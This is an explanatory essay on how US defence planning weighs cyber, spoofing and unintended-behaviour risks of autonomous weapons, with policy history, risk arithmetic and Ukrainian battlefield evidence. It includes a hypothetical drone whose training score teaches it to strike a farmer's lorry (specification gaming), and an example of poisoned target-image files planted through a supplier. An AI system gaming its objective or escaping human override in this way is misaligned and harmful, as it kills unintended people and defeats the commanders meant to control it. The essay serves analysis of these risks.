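# How military planning weighs cyber and unintended-behaviour risks of autonomous weapons

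## What autonomous weapons are and how they can fail

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Armed forces want such weapons largely because radio links fail in war. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says they are expected to allow operations where communications are degraded or denied. But this independence can also mean that nobody can stop the weapon when something goes wrong. Two dangers in particular complicate planning. An adversary may break into the weapon or deceive it, and the weapon's own software may carry out its task in a way that no commander intended.

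In a hypothetical but ordinary case, the operator of a small attack drone has marked a self-propelled gun through the drone's camera. When the drone is 400 metres from the gun, an enemy jammer cuts the radio link and the operator's screen goes blank. The drone can break off, leaving the gun to keep shelling the operator's side, or finish the attack alone. No one can send it an order over the failed link, so a planner has to make that choice weeks or months earlier, in the software and in the unit's orders. Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

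### How the US directive sorts weapons

Whether this drone counts as autonomous depends on what its operator did before the link dropped. The usual reference for this distinction is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive usually called DoDD 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days.

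Under the 2023 definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. One fielded example is the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which is a drone that waits in the air and then dives into its target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that the Switchblade's guidance can pursue a selected target after the data link drops. "Fire and forget" missiles are also semi-autonomous. So is the drone in the scene, even if it flies the last stretch with no human contact, provided that it attacks only the gun its operator marked.

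A weapon would be autonomous if its operator only sent it to a stretch of woodland to look for guns. Israel's Harpy has arguably met that description since the early 1990s because it detects enemy radar emitters and destroys them. Russia deployed a more recent example, the V2U, in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and Just Security mentions reports that it can find, select and attack a target with no operator involved.

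The directive treats operator-supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous ones. They select and engage targets by themselves, but an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The department has in mind uses such as defending a base or a crewed ship against a mass attack. The US Navy's Phalanx, already in service, is a radar-guided gun that in automatic mode selects and shoots down missiles closing on the ship, while the crew can order it to stop. The label can mislead when applied to drones. The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as operator-supervised, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each target, which would make them semi-autonomous in practice. Supervising a drone from a distance also requires a working link, and if that link is jammed, the operator can no longer step in.

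Outside the Pentagon, people tend to describe humans as "in the loop" (semi-autonomous), "on the loop" (operator-supervised) or "out of the loop" (fully autonomous). This shorthand can misdescribe US policy. In June 2026 a defence official told reporters that the directive keeps a human operator "in the loop", as quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive does not contain that phrase, but requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

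The boundary between the categories is also less firm than the definitions suggest. A "specific target group" means, for example, a particular formation of tanks rather than a type of tank. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a swarm is launched at a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. It is unclear whether hunting them down one by one still counts as attacking what a human selected. A real strike raised a similar difficulty on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), citing a New York Times investigation, reports that operators directed the drone to the station and its software then picked out a specific object there. Whether a human or the software selected the target depends on whether the target was the station or the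 object.

### One burning lorry, four causes

Planners most want to avoid an unintended engagement, which the directive defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, objected to a change in the definition's wording. The 2012 text covered force "resulting in damage to" unintended persons or objects, while the 2023 text covers force "against" them, which might exclude a strike that destroys civilian infrastructure without aiming at it. A Pentagon official said the change was intended to broaden the term. The clause on collateral damage partly addresses the objection, but it covers only damage that someone judges unacceptable.

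Suppose the drone finishes its attack and hits a farmer's lorry 200 metres from the gun. Someone standing on the road could not tell from the burning lorry why the drone hit it.

It may have been an ordinary malfunction, with no enemy interference. A coding error makes the tracking software lose the gun when smoke crosses the picture, and as the smoke clears, it fixes on the nearest shape of about the right size. Engineers reproduce the fault on a bench, correct the code and test it again with smoke.

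An enemy can also make an autonomous weapon fail by deceiving its sensors, even when the code has no errors. For example, a transmitter sends out counterfeit satellite-navigation signals (spoofing), and the drone computes its position 200 metres wrong. It then searches the wrong patch of ground, where there happens to be a lorry. A second source of position, such as onboard motion sensors, would help, together with a rule that the drone breaks off when the two positions disagree.

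That second source would be useless against intrusion, meaning unauthorised access to the weapon's software, data, links or supply chain. In this version, someone working for the enemy altered a file of target images at a subcontractor months earlier, so the drone's software now classes farm lorries as guns even though its position is accurate to the metre. Protection has to come from the factory and the network, through checks on suppliers, seals against tampering, and cryptographic signatures that let a drone reject an altered update. The unit also has to ground every other drone that received the file, because the intrusion has produced a shared fault, meaning the same flaw in every weapon running the same software.

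Goal-directed misbehaviour can occur without a fault or an attack. Suppose the developers trained the drone in a simulator that awarded points for destroying any vehicle before the battery ran out, and no points for breaking off. Over many simulated flights, the training would favour software that attacks whatever vehicle is within reach when the gun is hard to see. The drone would then do the same on a real mission, even with working parts, authentic files and no spoofing. The developers would have to change the scoring, retrain the software and look for other shortcuts they had not foreseen. Researchers call the best-documented form of this misbehaviour specification gaming, in which a system achieves a high score on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend.

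A repair based on the wrong diagnosis will therefore not fix the fault. Signed updates do not correct a badly chosen score, and retraining will not remove a corrupt supplier's changes if the corrupted file goes back in. Wreckage may not be enough to establish what happened. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia recovered an Nvidia computer and software that appeared to use visual recognition, but Outlook India still describes the target only as "believed to be" propane tanks. Investigators also cannot tell from a circuit board whether the operators wanted to hit those tanks. If they did, the strike was not an unintended engagement.

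The causes can also combine. Jamming cuts off the operator who might have noticed the drone's error in time to stop it hitting the lorry. An enemy who discovers that the drone defaults to the nearest vehicle can place a vehicle where he wants the drone to strike. This exploits a flaw in the drone's training without touching its software, so a planner who assigns cyber security and unintended behaviour to separate teams may find that neither has looked for it.

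### What counts as a failure

The Department of Defense defines failure broadly, as an actual or perceived loss of intended function or an inability to perform as intended or designed. The causes it lists include human error, software coding errors, "enemy cyber-attacks or infiltration into the industrial supply chain, jamming ..." and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Under this definition, a hacked drone has failed just as a drone with a software bug has, so a programme has to account for enemy action before it can call its weapon reliable.

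The list of causes does not include pursuit of a wrong goal, but it is open-ended, and the general wording probably covers the case anyway, because a drone that selects lorries instead of guns is not performing as its commander intended. The directive comes closest to addressing the problem in its rules for testing, which call for analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". It also requires proof before fielding that developers can reprogram a weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Neither provision specifies what causes such behaviour. A tester who used the listed causes as a checklist could pass the badly trained drone, unless the trials included a hidden gun with a lorry close by. Human Rights Watch observes that the department carried the list over from 2012. It is hard to judge from the text alone how much the omission matters in practice, since a competent tester can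 look for problems that no definition names.

Human Rights Watch points out that the earlier text called for weapons robust against failures that could lead to unintended engagements or to outsiders gaining control of the weapon. The 2023 revision dropped the reference to outsiders gaining control. An official said the deletion was for technical accuracy and that the word "control" had raised questions. Several other passages still mention interference by unauthorised parties, so the deletion does not mean the department has stopped caring about hijacking. But its glossary measures the reduction of failures only by unintended engagements, which is too narrow for intrusion. Hackers who steered a drone to their own airfield and landed it intact would not have caused an unintended engagement, but they could study its software and perhaps find a way into the rest of the fleet.

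### Risk, and who accepts it

In its simplest form, risk is the probability of an event multiplied by its consequence. Suppose one attack in 1,000 hits the wrong vehicle. A force that makes 10,000 attacks should then expect ten wrong strikes. If each kills two people, the expected toll is 20 deaths.

A planner who compares only the expected number of wrong strikes will miss how much the actual number can vary. Suppose a second fleet has no random faults but a 1-in-1,000 chance that an intruder has planted a flaw that sends all 10,000 attacks astray. The expected number of wrong strikes is again ten. In the first fleet, if the faults occur independently, the actual number will nearly always be between three and twenty. In the second, it will be zero 999 times out of 1,000 and 10,000 the other time, which few commanders would regard as the same risk.

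Breaking off the attack can also lead to harm, because the gun can keep firing. Let *p* be the probability that the drone, flying alone, hits the wrong thing, and *C* the resulting harm. Let *q* be the probability that it hits the gun, and *V* the harm the gun would otherwise do. If only expected harm counts, the drone should finish the attack when *q* × *V* is greater than *p* × *C*. The directive leaves room for this sort of trade-off. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which does not require never engaging targets. Human Rights Watch responds that never engaging may be the right policy for a weapon that targets people or operates without meaningful human control.

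Even in the Pentagon's view, commanders must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement however they weigh the risks. The weapon must also stay within the time, area and other constraints that match its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator. When the link to the operator is jammed, a drone may continue only if it can stay within those constraints; otherwise it must end the engagement.

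The least reliable term in the inequality is *p*. Trials give a fair estimate of how often a part breaks. But an enemy chooses when to spoof or intrude and will save a good method for when it matters most, so a peacetime record without such attacks is poor evidence of how likely they are in war. If a weapon has the wrong goal and nobody has noticed yet, there may be no record from which to estimate *p*.

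Mitigation lowers *p* or *C*. The planner can confine the drone to one square kilometre and ten minutes of searching, add the second source of position data, and fit a smaller warhead. The danger that remains is the residual risk, which the commander who orders the flight accepts. The directive does not define "residual risk", and it refers to Military Standard 882E for system safety.

The United States starts weighing these risks long before a field commander orders a weapon's use. Programme offices design the weapon and its safeguards, testers measure how it performs, lawyers review its legality, and senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The field commander decides last, relying on estimates that other people made under conditions that may since have changed.

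Those estimates need to be kept up to date, and there are signs that this may not always happen. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, without monitoring, a commander is unlikely to learn that the risk he accepted has grown.

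## The case for fielding quickly

People who want to field autonomous weapons quickly accept that some of them will go wrong. They argue that planners count the harm a weapon might do but not the harm that continues while an army waits for it. The plainest official statement of this view is in a January memorandum on AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), the name the US Department of Defense now uses. In it, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is AI researchers' term for how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it, so Hegseth was accepting some goal-directed misbehaviour in advance. He was writing about all military AI, including office software, and did not say how the risks compare for weapons in particular.

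### Jamming, speed and scarce operators

The drone in the earlier example lost its link 400 metres from the gun, and Ukrainian pilots often lose theirs at about that point. Russian units carry portable jammers that block radio signals within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable vehicle, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Her interviewees also reported that hills and buildings block the signal, that Ukrainian jammers interfere with Ukrainian drones, and that the link between pilot and drone can lag by two or three seconds.

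Autonomous terminal guidance counters jamming by letting the drone steer itself for the last part of the flight. The pilot finds a target on the video feed while the drone is still outside the jammed area, then flips a switch. An onboard computer then follows the target in the camera picture and steers towards it. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module for this that costs about $50 to $100. A pilot with the call sign Mex used the extra guidance to strike what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. He said there was "absolutely no way" he would have reached it otherwise, as reported by Reuters and relayed in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*. According to the newsletter Trench Art, short-range drones got such guidance on a large scale from 2025, and fixed-wing drones that strike further behind the front got it in 2026.

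Missiles and swarms leave little time for a human decision even when every link works. For this reason, Heins (2018), in *Letting Go of the Loop*, a paper he wrote as a US Air Force major at the Naval War College, urged commanders to "relinquish some control" to autonomous weapons. He cited a January 2018 attack in which 13 drones carrying explosives flew at two Russian bases in Syria. Russian defences dealt with most of them, but three still exploded on the ground. Heins calculated that if the attackers had sent 1,300 drones and the defenders had done equally well, 300 would have exploded. He also predicted that an adversary would automate killing in order to act faster than American forces could respond, leaving the United States "no choice" but to do the same.

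The case for machine speed is easiest to accept in defence. A missile closing on a ship is hard to mistake for a civilian vehicle, and navies already trust the Phalanx to fire on its own. Heins recommended starting with defensive weapons, partly because the public would tolerate them more readily. The war in Ukraine offers less support for machine speed in attacks on ground vehicles, since a drone pilot looking for a parked gun usually has time to choose it. Signal lag alone can make a fast-moving vehicle impossible to hit manually, but automatic guidance after the pilot has chosen the target solves that problem.

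Supporters also want each operator to control more weapons. A manually flown drone occupies a pilot for the whole flight, and Ukraine has fewer people to spare than Russia. Bondar reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. Ukraine's Hornet drones have more autonomy, because they can identify and track targets after their crews launch them towards an area. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites a BBC report in which Nick Brown of the defence analysts Janes said that "Ukraine can launch hundreds of these loitering munitions" at a rough area over 100 miles away. If the Hornet chooses which vehicle to attack once it arrives, it meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

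Drones that coordinate with one another are at an earlier stage. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, announced that the British Army had spent eight weeks experimenting with a swarm of eight drones. Brigadier Kieran Sheldon described such swarms as "groups of robots that are commanded as collaborative groups". The Army says it is interested in using them for support tasks such as reconnaissance, so the trial offers some evidence that soldiers can direct a small swarm but no evidence of how well they could supervise its attacks.

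### Why delay counts as a risk

Supporters therefore argue that waiting kills people. A reviewer who approves a weapon that later destroys a school bus can expect an inquiry. If the same reviewer delays the weapon for six months, soldiers may die under artillery that it would have destroyed, and nobody will trace those deaths to the reviewer. This gives reviewers a personal reason to be slow. Heins drew a parallel with the machine gun, which had proved itself repeatedly in colonial wars in Africa while European commanders clung to older ideas of how to fight, until they learned better in the First World War.

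Hegseth made a similar complaint about drones in the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*. He wrote that the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale" while its adversaries together build millions of unmanned systems a year.

Ukraine offers a striking example of how unmanned systems can save soldiers' lives. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that Ukrainian forces had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, with no Ukrainian casualties (The Decoder, *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*). But in a comparable operation near Kharkiv in December 2024, soldiers had steered the robots by remote control. Such operations show the value of keeping infantry out of range, but they are weaker evidence for letting software choose targets.

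### What the Ukrainian figures measure

The best-known figures come from a study by Bondar, who reports that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. Units that once needed eight or nine drones per target now often need only one or two.

Nobody measured these success rates in a controlled trial. Bondar bases them on agreement among several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies. Soldiers who fly these drones every week have relevant experience, but companies that sell guidance have an interest in a high figure, and units may have saved their scarce guided drones for the clearest targets. The lower figure also depends on the pilot's skill. Frontline operators told Bondar that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time,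 while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. Guidance may therefore less than double the hit rate of an expert pilot. A hit also means only an impact within a "reasonable radius", which may disable a tank without destroying it.

The sample was also small at the time. Ukraine began buying AI-guided drones in 2024 with an order for 10,000, compared with nearly two million drones of all kinds. Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

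In a newer test, from September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government-backed body that promotes defence technology, invited seven companies to attack a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on from at least 500 metres away, and finish the attack with the pilot's hands off the controls. To pass, a company had to hit the vehicle at least twice within three attempts. Six passed, according to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET.

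That result is consistent with Bondar's upper figure but does not confirm it. If every company's drone had a 75 per cent chance of hitting on each attempt, about six of the seven should pass. But if the hit rate were only 60 per cent, six or more would still pass nearly a quarter of the time. The ministry did not mention any jamming or any comparison with manually flown drones, so the trial cannot show how much guidance improved the hit rate. The ministry also did not publish how many wrong targets the drones hit.

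The ministry says that hits with AI guidance have risen tenfold since the start of the year. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* repeats the figure from the same officials. The growth shows that units want these drones. It does not measure accuracy, because flying ten times as many drones would produce about ten times as many hits even if accuracy stayed the same.

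A larger difficulty for American policy is that nearly all of this evidence concerns weapons that the US directive would class as semi-autonomous. In both Bondar's account and the ministry's trial, a pilot starts the attack and the software completes it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* says that drones with machine-learning functions still rely on an operator to identify the target. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a Ukrainian drone programmer called the present state "task-level autonomy". The hit rates are a good argument for fitting terminal guidance, but they do not show what happens when nobody has picked the target, as with the Hornet. The experts who praise that drone's range and accuracy gave no hit rate for it.

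### One hundred drones

Suppose a unit sends 100 drones against 100 enemy vehicles. At the midpoints of Bondar's ranges, 15 would hit under manual control and 75 with terminal guidance. With manual control, the unit would need 500 drones to get 75 hits.

Some guided drones may also strike something they should not. As before, let *V* be the harm that one successful hit prevents and *C* the harm from one unintended engagement. If guidance leads to *e* more unintended engagements per 100 drones than manual control does, the benefit of its 60 extra hits disappears when *e* × *C* equals 60 × *V*. Highly skilled pilots would hit about 40 vehicles unaided, so for them guidance adds only 35 hits and the benefit disappears when *e* × *C* equals 35 × *V*.

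| Harm of one unintended engagement, compared with the harm one hit prevents | Extra unintended engagements per 100 drones that cancel the gain, ordinary pilots | The same, highly skilled pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Cannot cancel it | Cannot cancel it |
| 10 times | 6 | 3.5 |
| 100 times | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 times | 0.06 | 0.035 |

In the top row, the gain remains even if every drone that misses its target hits something else, because only 25 of the 100 guided drones miss. A gun shelling a town might belong in this row, since destroying it could save as many people as a stray drone would kill. An empty supply truck on a road used by civilian buses might belong in the third row, where one extra mistake in about 170 flights would cancel the gain.

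Supporters could fairly reply that *e* may be negative. Manually flown drones also hit the wrong things, and any of the 85 that miss could do so. Even if a guided drone were as likely as a manual one to cause an unintended engagement, the unit would need only a fifth as many flights for the same number of hits, so it could expect fewer unintended engagements overall. Hit rates don't show whether guidance makes mistakes rarer or more common, and the Ukrainian figures include no rate of unintended engagements for either kind of drone.

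Small rates produce large totals at the scale of this war. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, credits drones with over 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Ukrainian forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. If all of those were guided attack drones and one in 1,000 made an extra mistake, there would be 200 extra unintended engagements a month, but also 120,000 extra hits. Even if *C* were 100 times *V*, the harm prevented would be six times the harm done, so a supporter can consider the 200 mistakes terrible and still want the drones.

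A similar calculation applies to delay. Suppose a unit flies 1,000 drones a month, *C* is ten times *V*, and testers ask for one more month with the guidance software. Waiting means 600 fewer hits. If the software then stays in use for two years, the delay is justified if the testers' corrections prevent at least one unintended engagement in every 400 flights. If enemy countermeasures make the software obsolete after three months, the corrections have to prevent at least one in every 50.

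Ukraine is closer to the three-month case. Bondar found that developers must keep retraining target-recognition software as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage, so software that goes through a long test could be out of date by the time it is approved. A navy buying a defensive gun that it expects to keep for decades has much more to gain from the extra month. The claim in Hegseth's strategy that "speed wins" is therefore better advice for some weapons than for others.

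### How the argument entered US policy

In his January strategy, Hegseth applied the argument to the whole department. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must remove, and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements. He told officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". In the terms used above, that instruction sets *V* to its wartime value even in peacetime.

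The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without an announcement. Bloomberg obtained the text and reported on it in June, in a story republished by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from current practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' own progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision came out of a multi-year process, so the January strategy was probably not its only cause.

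The same doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI. It says that relying on AI exclusively "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires clear ethical guidelines, which the document does not provide. Forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". An appendix adds that automation does not replace human thinking, and that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. Asked about the story, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That can be true only if older automatic weapons such as the Phalanx do not count as AI.

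On 28 September, Hegseth signed a memorandum that made delay a formal category of risk for counter-drone systems, the sensors, jammers and weapons that detect drones or bring them down. It covers only those systems, so a programme office could not use it to field an attack drone sooner. It does not change the existing rules on the operational use of counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal contracting.

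Officials who review counter-drone requests must treat delay as an operational risk, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*. Anyone who rejects a request must send a signed explanation to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation. ExecutiveGov adds that approvers will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing points to "low or manageable risk", so that troops can use a system while officials complete the longer-term documentation. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change has created new risk.

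Hegseth's corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). According to a footnote, the new version was issued to remove language about a deputy general counsel for unmanned programmes. Completed legal reviews now reach the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. Vincent's account does not suggest that Hegseth withdrew the interim approvals.

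The memorandum addresses the reviewer's incentive to be slow, because a refusal now leaves a written record that names the official responsible. It also suits the weapons for which the argument from speed is strongest. But if officials must justify every refusal in writing to a higher office, some will approve a doubtful system to avoid the trouble.

Attack drones come under a different initiative, Project Agincourt, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. The project is to create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer and bring the military's scattered drone efforts into it. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each service will also set up its own component. The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, want a commander nominated by 7 January 2027 and the command's first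 operational capability by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new unified command needs authorisation from Congress. West and Strasiser wrote that if legislation does not come, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

### The missing number

Hegseth claims that one risk outweighs another, so it should be possible to ask for the size of each. The public documents give many figures for time, and Project Agincourt has a schedule. The January strategy calls for the latest commercial AI models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and for monthly reports on the speed of deployment. The counter-drone memorandum allows ten days for a legal review and requires requesters to notify Hegseth's office if they have no answer after 30 days.

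As far as their public text and press accounts show, none of these documents sets a number for the risk the department is accepting. "Low or manageable" has no published threshold, and no one has announced a rate of unintended engagements at which fielding would stop.

In supporters' defence, the older directive refers only to "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements, so the lack of a number predates Hegseth. A single figure for every weapon would also make little sense, because the break-even rate varies so much with the target and its surroundings. Individual programmes may have their own limits in classified papers, and the January strategy has a classified annex. But a general instruction that speed outweighs risk applies to officials who may have no such limit to follow, and it covers weapons from both ends of the table.

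Not everyone close to the fighting thinks the balance is settled. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert told the Ukrainian news agency UNN that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could suffer an error on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians. He therefore expected operators to remain necessary in the medium term, although he also saw autonomy as an answer to jamming.

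West and Strasiser have promised a better basis for such judgements. In a letter of 19 October, reported by the government technology outlet MeriTalk, they wrote that "evidence will decide outcomes" and that competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems the military buys in quantity. The letter gave no date for the start of operational testing. Combat could eventually supply the missing rate if someone counts strikes on wrong targets as carefully as hits, but only after those strikes had happened.

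## The case for fielding under rules and review

Others argue that the risks of autonomous weapons are serious but manageable if each weapon passes defined checks before it is used in combat. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, is one of the best-known defenders of this view. He ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which receives the services' requests for review, when the department reissued DoDD 3000.09 in 2023. Commanders such as Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, share this view. The directive requires his command to design and test its own autonomous weapons and submit them for approval.

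Supporters of review accept that no weapon will be perfect and that delay has drawbacks. They argue that rules known in advance can even speed up a programme, because engineers can design to meet them and soldiers are more willing to rely on a weapon that someone has already tried to break. Whether they are right depends on what the checks require and how easily a weapon can be fielded without passing them.

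### Which weapons need senior review

The directive applies to armed systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, lethal or not. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also does not cover autonomous systems that are not weapons, which probably include software that recommends targets to a headquarters.

Every weapon covered by the directive must go through testing and legal review. Some also need senior review, in which top Pentagon officials must approve the weapon twice. The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode for choosing their own targets. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that protect a base or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft from very fast or overwhelming attacks, as the Phalanx does. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles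 and vessels. The last exemption is for autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which might include a jammer that picks which drones to jam.

The exemptions from senior review for autonomous weapons apply only to attacks on "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. An autonomous gun designed to shoot at soldiers would therefore need review even if it only guarded a base.

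The service or agency that develops a weapon must submit it if it needs review, so in practice the developer is the first to judge whether it does. Anyone who claims an exemption must document the claim before formal development and again before fielding. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists will advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if the developer asks. A service that wants to field a weapon quickly has a reason to call a new mode semi-autonomous, and the term "specific target group" is vague enough to give it some room to do so.

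### One drone in the flowchart

The directive includes a flowchart for sorting weapons. Suppose the maker of the small attack drone in the earlier example offers a new version. The old drone attacked only the gun its operator had marked, so it was classed as purely semi-autonomous at the first question and went no further. The new version adds a search mode, in which the operator draws a box around a wood and the drone searches it for self-propelled guns and attacks what it finds. The operator can still mark targets by hand, but a weapon with both modes needs the same approval as one that is always autonomous. No earlier approval covers the drone, so it moves on to the next question.

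The remaining questions cover the other exemptions. The drone flies out to destroy guns, so it is not intercepting an attack on a base, a crewed ship or an uncrewed vehicle. It carries explosives, so it does not qualify as non-lethal either, and without an exemption it needs senior review.

Three officials have to approve it at each stage, after verifying a list of conditions. The main ones are these.

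| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | The controls, doctrine and training have proved that they can |
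| Security | The design includes protection against tampering and cyber attack | The protection is in place, with a regime for monitoring changes |
| Testing | Plans cover realistic conditions and possible enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in those conditions, and engineers have shown that they can reprogram it fast enough |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review of the weapon |

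The vice chairman, who is a serving officer, and the two under secretaries, who are civilians with different responsibilities, can each stop the drone. A weapon that appeals to the people buying it therefore still has to satisfy someone who isn't buying it.

For a major programme, formal development begins at what the Pentagon calls Milestone B, and for smaller ones it begins after a preliminary design review. Engineers can still change a design fairly cheaply at that stage. If the department will develop a weapon and then field it, the directive requires one review before formal development and another before fielding. This wording seems to mean that a finished commercial product, such as a ready-made drone, needs only the second review.

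At the first review, the drone's designers propose to confine each search to one square kilometre and ten minutes. The officials must verify that the drone will keep to limits like these, or else break off or ask for input. They must also verify that its way of choosing targets "accounts for risks to non-targets", such as the farmer's lorry. A good reviewer would ask what the drone does when it finds no gun, and might learn that its simulator awarded no points for breaking off. The directive does not tell reviewers to examine how developers scored the training, so whether this was discovered would depend on the individual reviewer.

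The tests that follow must provide enough confidence that the weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". For the drone, that should mean a trial against a team that can jam it, spoof its navigation, build dummy guns and park lorries beside real ones. To count as adaptive, the team should also be free to change its methods after seeing which worked. Cyber testing must also be iterative, so the testers attack the software, the developers repair it, and the testers attack it again. These requirements apply under every buying procedure, including the fast ones.

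The directive requires tests to meet a standard that matches the harm an unintended engagement or outside interference could do, and sets no general pass mark. Officials might accept a short trial for a drone with a small warhead over open fields and want a much longer one for a drone that will look for targets in a suburb. The directive also makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". A threshold for drones of this type would supply the number missing from Hegseth's strategy.

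The drone's screen must also make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the drone will perform, report the drone's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, add that people must be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Nobody can do that to a drone in the air if its link is jammed, so the unit has to rely on the ten-minute limit to contain it, though it can still refuse to launch another.

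### After the drone enters service

Fielding means any operational use, including that of prototypes, so a service can't avoid the second review by calling the weapons it sends into combat prototypes.

The drone's software will keep changing after approval, and any change made after initial operational testing must be tested to check whether it has weakened critical safety features. Testers also look for new operating states, which are roughly the modes a weapon can be in, such as searching, tracking and attacking. Suppose an update allows the drone to go back to searching when it loses a gun in the smoke. The update adds a path from attacking to searching without adding a mode, so the drone may now choose a second target at a point in the flight where it previously could not. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation can order a new test of the whole weapon because of a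 change like that.

The senior officials must also approve the drone again, at both stages, if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those in the original approval. Teaching it to hunt rocket launchers might qualify, and so might a new kind of Russian decoy. An enemy could therefore trigger a new review by changing tactics.

How officials interpret "substantially" will decide whether the rules suit this kind of weapon. If every retraining of the target-recognition software needed approval from three of the most senior people in the Pentagon, the drone would always be out of date. If no retraining needed it, the drone in use after a year or two would no longer be the one they had approved. The directive gives no example of a change just large enough to require new approval.

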